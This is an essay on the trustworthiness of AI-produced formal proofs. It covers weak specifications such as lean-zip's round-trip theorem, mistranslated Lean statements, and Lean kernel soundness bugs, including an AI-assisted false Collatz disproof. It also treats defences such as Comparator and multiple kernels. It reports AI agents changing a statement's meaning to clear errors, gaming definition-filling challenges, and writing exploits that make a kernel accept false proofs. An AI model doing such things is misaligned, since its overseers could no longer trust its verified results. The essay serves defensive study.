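zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, had Claude write a version of it in Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, has this main theorem:

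decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

It holds for every compression level and all data under 1 GB. De Moura attributes the size limit to the way the AI model built the proof.

This equation also holds if `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged, or if both reverse the order of the bytes. The theorem is therefore too weak as a specification of zlib, because it does not require the compressed data to be in zlib's format, or even to be smaller than the original.

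De Moura also mentions the same kind of theorem for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, and for the gzip format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* also lists proofs covering Huffman codes and the CRC32 checksum. Neither account describes a theorem that lean-zip's output follows the published format. De Moura's evidence for that comes from testing, since lean-zip passes zlib's existing test suite, which functions that do nothing would be unlikely to pass. So the objection applies to the main theorem as a specification and does not show that anything is wrong with the program.

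The theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, not damaged or malicious files. No theorem covers the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, where fuzzing later found a bug.

Also proving that `decompress` accepts exactly the valid zlib streams and returns the data they encode would close much of the gap. The main theorem would then imply that `compress` produces a valid encoding of its input, since `decompress` would otherwise reject it or return something else. Functions that do nothing would fail. A compressor that never makes anything smaller could still pass, because DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data. The specification can't require every output to be smaller than its input. There are 2ⁿ inputs of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter bit strings, so no lossless compressor can shrink them all.

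Such a theorem needs a formal version of the standard, which is another translation from English. Senjak (2018) wrote one for Deflate in Coq, conceded that it "can itself not be verified", and tested it on a standard collection of files.

A theorem about a format's internals can be much more specific than a round trip. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, written in Lean. It decodes symbols with a table of states, and AI models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the function that builds the table:

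- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for.
- Every step from a state leads to a valid state.
- For each symbol that can occur and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to the target.

A function that returned an empty table would violate the first property. But the theorem applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it vacuously. Ordinary tests using the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard rule out such a function.

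### How often translations into Lean are wrong

A statement compiles in Lean if its syntax is correct and its types fit together. Developers of AI translators often report how many statements compile, but weak, vacuous and altered statements compile too. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the translations that compile are also faithful. They had AI models translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each translation that compiled, and the team accepted it as faithful only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

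The team's own agent was GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching and running Lean. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), and the judges accepted 131 of them (57.7% of all statements). Three people reviewed the other 67 in a blinded test, and the majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The judges rarely accepted wrong translations, as an expert who checked 70 accepted ones agreed with 67.

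One of the statements is that a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the assumption that the matrices are invertible. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, gives every matrix an "inverse", which is the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

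Another statement gives two conditions for a complex function *g* to have a logarithm. *g* must never be zero, and it must turn every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The translation of the second condition never used the loop, so the condition always held. The translated statement therefore said that every function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane without the origin.

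Letting the agent run Lean and correct its errors helped more than any other tool, but it also produced many wrong statements. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean as the only tool, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. An agent can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Long runs were a warning sign, because the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

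Newer AI models do far better. With one attempt per statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83.3% of their translations accepted by GPT-5.2, which had accepted only 20.7% of its own under the same conditions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations from the newer models that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, and classified only four as translation errors. This probably understates the errors somewhat, because the review had missed about one error in six when the team tested it against human verdicts, Opus reviewed some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted ones. The textbooks may also have been in the training data of Astra and Opus.

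As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of the faithful translations and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of its rejections are justified.

Advanced mathematics is harder to translate because a translator may first have to define concepts that Mathlib lacks. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, collected about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. The best open model tested translated 9.8% of the theorem statements correctly. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%. Current leading models would surely score higher. An automatic judge graded the translations, and such judges were right on only 56–86% of 200 hand-labeled examples.

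Benchmarks for theorem provers can also contain mistranslated statements. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published AI proofs of competition problems from a benchmark called miniF2F. The kernel accepted all of them, and none contained `sorry`, although 11 relied on `native_decide`. But among the test problems solved by DeepSeek's prover, a text-similarity program flagged 15.2% as differing from their English versions. This is a rough estimate. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found by hand, but the two methods may not have flagged the same problems.

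### An Erdős problem that was easier than intended

In late 2025, an AI system solved an open problem in a version much easier than the one mathematicians had worked on. It was number 124 on Erdős Problems, a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each: 1, 3, 9 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once? The general question allows any different bases *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ of at least 3 that satisfy

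1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the question to Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof that Lean accepted.

The short proof considers all the powers in order of size. If *x* is the next power, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Summing over all bases gives at least *x* − 1, so *x* is at most one larger than the total so far. Every whole number can therefore be written in this way.

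The argument depends on the three 1s. Without them, the running total in the example is three lower and the argument fails. In an earlier paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question that excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s, and requires the bases to have no common factor. Aristotle's proof did not settle that version. The Lean statement followed the wording on the website, and Erdős had left out the restriction in later papers, so it is not clear which question he meant. Even a perfect translation into Lean would not have prevented the confusion, because the English was already ambiguous.

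### Translating back into English

Nobody can prove that a translation is faithful, so people test it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), an AI model translates a rule *N* into a formula *F*₁, translates *F*₁ back into English as *N′*, and then translates *N′* into a second formula, *F*₂. An SMT solver checks whether *F*₁ and *F*₂ are equivalent. If they are not, the AI model decides which step went wrong and repairs it.

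The team tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, the two formulas agreed for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the AI model and the type of law. After up to three rounds of repair, they agreed for 79–86%.

The check has a serious weakness, because *F*₂ depends on *N* only through *F*₁. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless the road is divided, and *F*₁ leaves out the exception. An accurate back-translation leaves it out too, so *F*₂ does as well, and the solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent. A single error by the AI model, followed by two accurate translations, is therefore enough for a wrong formula to pass the check.

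Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such an omission can pass, and they use a separate language model to compare *N* with *N′*. That model flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed, though its judgments are unreliable on legal text. More agreement after repair is not necessarily an improvement, because Claude blamed the last step in more than half of its diagnoses, and repairing that step changes *F*₂ but not *F*₁.

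One of the researchers also compared 25 of the formalizations with the original rules, without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed the solver's check, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor errors. This sample is too small to show how well the check separates good translations from bad ones.

Important details can also disappear when a formal statement is translated into English. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example in which, after an element is inserted into a Java list, the chosen position must hold that element. One formal version of this requirement compares the two elements in a way that crashes if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. The English description of this version matched the requirement, and an AI judge gave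 it full marks. Running the formal version on generated inputs exposed the crash.

Their tool, Monty, then looks for a concrete case in which two candidate translations differ and asks the programmer which outcome is right. The programmer can answer without reading formal logic, and the answer does not depend on whether the AI model interpreted the requirement correctly. But if all the candidates share an error, they do not differ on it, so Monty never asks about it. The experiments used software supplied with the correct answers in place of real programmers.

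Mohammad and Sheikh test a formal statement by checking which claims follow from it. For example, if a translation of "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" drops the hypothesis, it implies that 3² is even. That claim does not follow from the original, so a prover can detect the change. An AI model generates these test claims by comparing the English statement with a deliberately altered copy. On a benchmark of 2,183 statement pairs, the method detected 89.6% of the altered translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge detected 63.3% of the altered translations. Mohammad and Sheikh also report that Lean's type checker detected 41.2%, which is puzzling because they define the alterations as ones that keep a statement well-typed.

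An AI model also has to translate the test claims into Lean. If it wrongly assumes that the natural numbers start at 1, it may make the same mistake in both the statement and the tests, which will then agree. Mohammad and Sheikh accept that their method cannot detect differences in convention that don't change any test result, and they propose a separate structural check for these.

Using a different AI model for the second opinion helps less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted, but they warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, since different AI models tend to make the same errors.

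### Negations and wrong programs

A prover can also try to prove the negation of a formal statement. If it succeeds, the statement is false, so either the translation or the original is wrong. This would expose the mistake in the matrix example, where the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. The same AI model can write the translation and search for the counterexample, because the kernel checks the result. Yang and colleagues include such a search in their audit.

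Trying to prove a statement's negation won't reveal that the statement is true but too weak, because the negation of a true statement has no proof. Vacuous statements are also true, so they need another test, which is to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses require a list with a length below 0, this takes one step. If the prover finds no contradiction, the hypotheses may still be impossible to satisfy.

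One can find weak specifications by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the specifications reject them. The program that returns an empty list would have exposed the weak specification of sorting, and the functions that do nothing expose the weakness of lean-zip's main theorem. This test can fail when the same AI model writes both the specification and the wrong programs. A model that omitted the requirement that sorting preserve the elements may also fail to write a program that loses them. A fixed set of wrong programs, such as ones that return the input, an empty result or a constant, reduces this risk and takes almost no effort to try on any specification.

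De Moura recommends using a simple, slow program as the specification. An AI model then writes a fast program and proves that its output always matches the simple program's. For sorting, this rules out a program that always returns an empty list or a list of zeros, because the simple program determines the output for every input. But any mistake in the simple program becomes part of the specification, so somebody still has to read it. If the same AI model wrote both programs from the same misunderstanding, the proof would still succeed.

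### Reading the formal statement

People can also read the formal statement. This is practical when the statement is short, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, but much less practical for the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics behind the Signal proofs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project on another compression library in which AI agents constructed the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the formal models and specifications.

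Human readers make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers judge 59 translations by Aristotle, and any two reviewers agreed on 76–91% of them. When they reviewed the agent's translations, the majority approved two that Lean later confirmed were wrong. One of these had dropped the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false. A reader also has to know the definitions behind the symbols. Someone who doesn't know what Mathlib does with singular matrices is unlikely to spot the error in the matrix example.

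A person who reads the formal text is unlikely to repeat the AI model's errors exactly. Someone who relies on the model's explanation instead loses that advantage. De Moura suggests that AI systems could explain specifications in plain language to non-experts. But a model that was asked for a sorting program and specified only that the output be in ascending order might well explain its specification as "the output is the sorted list".

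### The displayed statement and the checked statement

Even a careful reader relies on the prover to display the statement it checked. A prover stores statements in an internal form, which the kernel checks, and converts them into readable text for the screen. An error or omission in this conversion can mislead the reader even though the proof is valid. Robert Pollack raised this problem in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998).

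Freek Wiedijk later introduced the term Pollack consistency, which is closely related to whether a prover can correctly read back the statements it prints. His *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) showed that many provers failed this test.

Lean's handling of fractions is an example. With rational numbers, one half plus one half equals one, and Lean by default displays the theorem as

```
1 / 2 + 1 / 2 = 1
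```

The display leaves out that these are rational numbers. If someone copies this line back into Lean, Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Then 1 / 2 is 0, and the line means 0 = 1. A setting makes Lean display the types of numbers, which removes this ambiguity. But authors can also define their own notation, so a familiar symbol may mean something else in a particular file.

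People can guard against this by writing the statement themselves, in standard notation and in a file that the AI model cannot change, and having Lean confirm that the proof is of exactly that statement. The reader then no longer depends on the display, but still has to know how Lean interprets the notation. Someone who enters "1 / 2 * n < 1 for every natural number n", with fractions in mind, can get a valid proof, because Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0 when it divides natural numbers. With real fractions, the claim already fails at *n* = 2.

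## Errors in proof checkers

Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker, even if the formal statement was written with care. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that someone who exploits such a bug in Lean can get the kernel to certify a proof of `False`, a proposition that by definition has no proof.

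Any statement follows from `False`, just as F* could prove any claim from the contradictory assumption in the Ed25519 program. That assumption affected only one function, and anyone who searched the code could find it. But anyone who uses the proof assistant can exploit a bug in its kernel, whatever they are proving.

Proofs that do not rely on the bug remain valid. Once the developers fix the kernel, people can recheck their old proofs, and any that relied on the bug will fail.

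### Proof files that run their own code

The usual protection against soundness bugs is a small kernel that rechecks every finished proof. Klaus and colleagues relied on this protection in May 2026 when they wrote that, in their Rust pipeline, "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

Lean weakens this protection because a Lean file is also a program. Tactics are ordinary Lean code, and a file can define its own, which Lean runs while checking the file. That code runs in the same process as the kernel and shares its memory. It can add a theorem to the list of accepted ones without sending it to the kernel, or change the notation so that a statement means something else. It can also tamper with other files on the computer. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich called this arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute soundness".

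The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For honest proofs, it is usually enough to check that Lean reports no errors and look at the list of axioms. The tool lean4checker also passes the stored theorems through the kernel again, which catches any that skipped it. But the user has to build the file first, and a determined attacker's code may take over the computer during the build.

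### How Comparator checks an untrusted proof

Comparator, a tool that the Lean FRO first developed for AI mathematics competitions, is meant for malicious proofs. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party, which may be an AI model, supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

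1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the solution's code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the result as plain data, and the remaining steps take place outside the sandbox, where the solution's code no longer runs.
3. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
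5. It passes the exported solution through the kernel again.

A solution that redefines "prime" to make the theorem easier fails at step 3. The false proof based on Lean's two definitions of a string operation would fail at step 4, because it needs an extra axiom. Adding a theorem without having the kernel check it doesn't help, because the kernel rechecks everything at step 5.

Comparator's check is reliable only if the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. It also depends on the sandbox being secure. The instructions include a precaution against a known sandbox weakness that a later version of Linux was due to fix.

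Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which makes them easy to game. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They write a challenge that requires a proposition *A* and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when *A* does, expecting *A* to be "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself as *A*. The proof is then trivial and passes every check, so Comparator's developers say that someone or something else must always review such answers.

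### Rocq, and Lean's first bug of July 2026

In 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude to find seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, attributes earlier soundness bugs in Rocq to the many interacting features in its kernel, and says that news of such bugs was part of the reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its history. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

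On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished definition must not refer to local variables, which have no meaning outside the place that introduced them. Lean's kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs.

Malicious code could exploit the bug to prove `False`, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which does not run the solution's code alongside the kernel.

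### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

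The disproof was wrong. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem (quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). They released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a user can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. Lean's kernel checks a nested type by translating it into a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its values used, the translation dropped that parameter, so the kernel never type-checked the argument the user had supplied for it and missed any error there.

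Lean normally checks this argument before the definition reaches the kernel, so an honest user would have seen an error. Exploiting the bug required code that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one survived export because the faulty definition was part of the proof data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warned that the bug could also be exploited through Comparator.

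nanoda did check the argument, but Kumar's file passed a week-old version of it because of an unrelated flaw. That version did not verify a type name in expressions that extract one field from a structure. In the place where Lean's kernel did not look, the file had an expression that the old nanoda misjudged. Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda, and the fix came a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file.

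Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

Lean's official kernel was not verified, so Kleppmann's claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker does not apply here. The claim by Klaus and colleagues still holds for an AI model that makes ordinary mistakes, but not for one that can write code to exploit the kernel. Running Comparator with only the official kernel would not have prevented such an exploit.

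### More kernel bugs in August

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists 12 changes to improve soundness and robustness. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof past Comparator unless Comparator also used an external kernel such as nanoda.

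The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further repairs, released on August 21. One was to the test that decides whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which disabled a safeguard. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers repaired the test but had to separately fix a copy of the old version in another file.

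Another bug was in a cache. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition can miss some equalities, so it may confirm *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but fail to confirm *a* = *c*. To save time, the kernel cached positive results and combined them. It could therefore reject *a* = *c* when checking it alone but accept it after confirming the other two. Combining the results is mathematically valid, but it made the outcome depend on the order of the checks, and two parts of a definition that were supposed to match could come out different. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two separate proofs of `False`.

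There were also problems below the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and it stored this count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the count could overflow, as the midpoint did in binary search. Lean could then free memory that was still in use, and an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Lean's official Linux releases also included an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, that gave wrong results in rare cases.

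According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (September 2026), AI adversarial testing found three soundness issues. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported them and that one led to the two exploits, so these issues overlap with those repaired in August.

### Several kernels against one attacker

The obvious defense is to check each proof with several kernels. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one random bad proof in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million. Without that assumption, the formula is

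P(both accept) = P(*A* accepts) × P(*B* accepts, given that *A* accepts)

The second factor can be far larger than 1 in 10,000. If *B* has the same flaw as *A*, it is close to 1 for proofs that exploit the flaw. The bugs of July and August show how often the other kernels shared a problem:

| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Not shared, but an old version accepted the file because of another flaw | Shared |
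| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Cache of equality answers | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing reference count | Unaffected | Runs on the same Lean runtime |

lean4lean is an alternative kernel written in Lean. It had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. nanoda's code is more independent, but its authors had to implement the same complicated rules, and people can make the same mistake separately.

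An attacker chooses which proofs to submit, so the odds of fooling two checkers are higher than one in 100 million, even if their flaws are entirely different. The odds depend on whether each checker has a flaw the attacker can find and use. Suppose each checker has a one in two chance of having such a flaw in any given month. If the chances are independent and the attacker can always combine the flaws, a single checker is vulnerable in half of all months, two together in a quarter, and four together in a sixteenth. Extra checkers still help, but much less than in the first calculation.

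Combining flaws takes some skill, because every checker reads the whole file. If an attacker put a separate exploit for each checker in the same file, nanoda would reject the step that only Lean wrongly accepts. In the Collatz file, the faulty expression had to be in a place that Lean ignored and of a kind that nanoda checked incorrectly. Some pairs of flaws probably cannot be combined this way.

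De Moura concludes in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the file needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This seems right, if incomplete. An attacker needs a usable flaw in every kernel, and fixing the flaw in any one of them is enough for that kernel to reject the file. People who keep proof files can also recheck them after developers have fixed more bugs. As Lean (2026) observes, when two kernels disagree, developers have a specific file to investigate, which exposes bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

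In July, Comparator users had to install the nanoda kernel separately and switch it on. Lean now comes with five kernels. For proofs that may be malicious, The Lean Language Reference recommends always using Comparator's `--paranoid` option, which checks each proof with several kernels. These kernels all read the same exported data, so an error in Comparator could still make all of them give the wrong result.

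The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests kernels on good and bad proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. Such tests can catch old bugs that return, but they include only the kinds of bad proof that somebody has already thought of.

### Kernels with a correctness proof

A proof about a kernel's code can also rule out flaws that nobody has thought of. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that Lean could be used to prove things about its code. Lean4lean is fast enough for real use. It checked Lean's mathematical library and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel.

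Carneiro defined Lean's logic formally and proved that the main functions of lean4lean follow it. These functions work out the types of expressions, simplify expressions, and compare them. The proof does not yet cover inductive types or the step that adds a new definition to those already accepted, which a usable kernel needs. The Collatz bug was in the code that handles inductive types, so the existing proof could not have exposed it.

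The work had already exposed a bug in Lean. To save time, Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to record whether it contains variables that still need a value. When the function that calculates this number overflowed on an extremely deeply nested expression, Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means that there are no such variables. The kernel could then treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant, which was enough to prove a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug after trying and failing to prove the function correct. The developers changed the code so that the program crashes instead, which stops the exploit, but Carneiro's proof still relies on an assumption about this function that is, strictly speaking, false.

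Lean now also includes two kernels that the reference manual describes as verified, con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. A verified kernel still depends on the compiler and the hardware, and one written in Lean also depends on Lean's runtime, where the reference counts overflowed. If Lean's official kernel is used to check the verified kernel's correctness proof, a soundness bug in the official kernel could in principle make that proof worthless, though an honest proof is unlikely to trigger one.

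A proof that a kernel follows Lean's logic also doesn't show that the logic is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove a contradiction. For many safety properties, consistency is all that people need to assume. Suppose Lean proves that no run of a program ever breaks some rule, but the claim is false. Then some run breaks the rule after a finite number of steps, and Lean can prove this by working through those steps. Lean would then prove both the claim and its negation, which is impossible if the logic is consistent. So if the logic is consistent, the claim is true of the formal model.

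By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, but mathematicians have good reasons to believe it is consistent. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes Lean's logic as only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Carneiro proved an earlier version of the logic consistent, assuming standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets, though that proof does not directly cover the features added in Lean 4. According to de Moura's postmortem, the Collatz bug was an error in the program. The other bugs described here were also fixed by changing the code, not the logic.

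### Turning complicated definitions into simpler ones

Another defense is to move work out of the kernel. Lean 3 translated nested inductive types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. A mistake in the translation could produce a definition that the kernel rejected or that did not mean what the user intended, but it could not make the kernel accept a contradiction. Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel because that was faster, and the Collatz bug was in the translation code.

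A proposal in the Zulip Chat Archive would move the construction back out of the kernel, which would then only check the result. Its deliberately silly example defines the natural numbers as lists whose elements are all the same. Zero is the empty list, and adding 1 means adding an element, so 3 is a list of three elements. If the kernel already accepts lists, and the new definitions obey the rules expected of natural numbers, nobody has to trust the program that produced them. Breitner has since developed lean-inductive-models, a tool that rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

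After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, discussed the broader question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Hacker News commenters on the post pointed to HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has about 500 lines. That kernel does almost no computation, so recursive functions, for example, have to be built from simpler steps outside it. Lean and Rocq evaluate recursive functions in the kernel, which makes proofs by computation much more convenient. But the kernel then needs rules for which definitions to allow, and a mistake in those rules can be a soundness bug.

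Lean is in between. Carneiro notes that Lean generates a fixed recursion rule for each inductive type, so it doesn't need the complicated check that Rocq uses to make sure recursive functions end. That check has caused soundness bugs in Rocq. Moving the remaining constructions out of Lean's kernel would probably make checking slower, but speed matters less for a final check than for everyday work in an editor.

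### SMT solvers

Dafny has no kernel to catch Z3's errors, and Z3 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, much of it elaborate shortcuts for speed. When a solver reports values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substitution. But a program passes verification when the solver reports that no such values exist, and that report includes nothing to check unless the solver also produces a proof.

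A proof checker's mistake can do as much damage in Dafny as in Lean. If an error in Z3 made Dafny accept a lemma whose postcondition is "false", calling that lemma would let any function pass verification against any specification.

Some automatic provers produce proofs, and *The Equational Theories Project* describes tools that turn these into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel checks. An error in the prover then makes the check fail instead of producing a false theorem. However, the proofs can be very large, and some provers cannot produce them for every kind of formula they handle.

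Running a second solver on the same formulas would catch some errors in Z3. It would not catch errors in Boogie, which generates the formulas from the Dafny program, because both solvers would receive the same wrong formula.

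## Bugs found in formally verified systems

A soundness bug like those in Lean's kernel could in principle invalidate any proof. But in the verified systems that outsiders have examined most closely, the bugs came from unverified code, wrong formal statements, and the software around and beneath the proof.

### Three verified distributed systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes of distributed systems, which run on several servers and must stay consistent even when messages get lost or servers crash. IronFleet's developers proved their code correct in Dafny, and the other two teams used Coq. Fonseca and colleagues read the code of all three, ran it with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

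"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for a bug in the verified protocols (the rules by which the servers coordinate) and found none.

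One of the shim bugs is in Chapar, a data store that keeps copies on several servers. Chapar is supposed to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. The team's test violated this in five steps:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key` and then replaces it with "Request". A's server sends both updates to the other servers.
2. Client B, on a second server, reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
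3. The network delivers the "NA" update to a third server again.
4. The third server checks whether it has already applied everything that "NA" depends on. It has, so it applies "NA" again and overwrites "Request".
5. Client C, on the third server, reads "Reply" under `key-effect` but finds "NA" under `key`.

Chapar's verified algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchange updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder messages. The theorem is true, but the shim does not meet this assumption. The same mismatch caused a second bug. When the network drops an update, no server resends it, and later updates that depend on it wait forever. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if communication works as their formal semantics requires, and suggested fixes such as acknowledging each message.

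Three Verdi bugs involved the disk. In one, Verdi erased its old data snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed the data.

Two of the shim bugs came from layers beneath the shim's own code. In Chapar, an OCaml library function that failed to send an oversized message kept the first part and could attach it to later messages, so servers could store data that no client had sent. In Verdi, the leading server could crash when another server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, because the function that collected those requests called itself once for each one and ran out of stack memory. Coq had generated this function from verified code, but the verification missed the bug because functions in Coq's logic never run out of memory.

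The specification bugs did not affect users. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server does filter out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the code still passed verification. If a client resent "add 1" because the reply got lost, the changed server could add 2. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. The other specification bug was in a Chapar example program, where an assertion tested the wrong variable and so was always true.

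The most serious tool bug made IronFleet's build program accept any code, even a program that asserted "false". Dafny printed the number of errors that Z3 had found, followed by a second message if Z3 had crashed. The build program read only the first message, which reported no errors after a crash because Z3 had not checked anything. Z3 crashed in the distributed version because the developers had packaged a 64-bit Z3 with 32-bit libraries. The bug was not in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

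### CompCert and randomly generated programs

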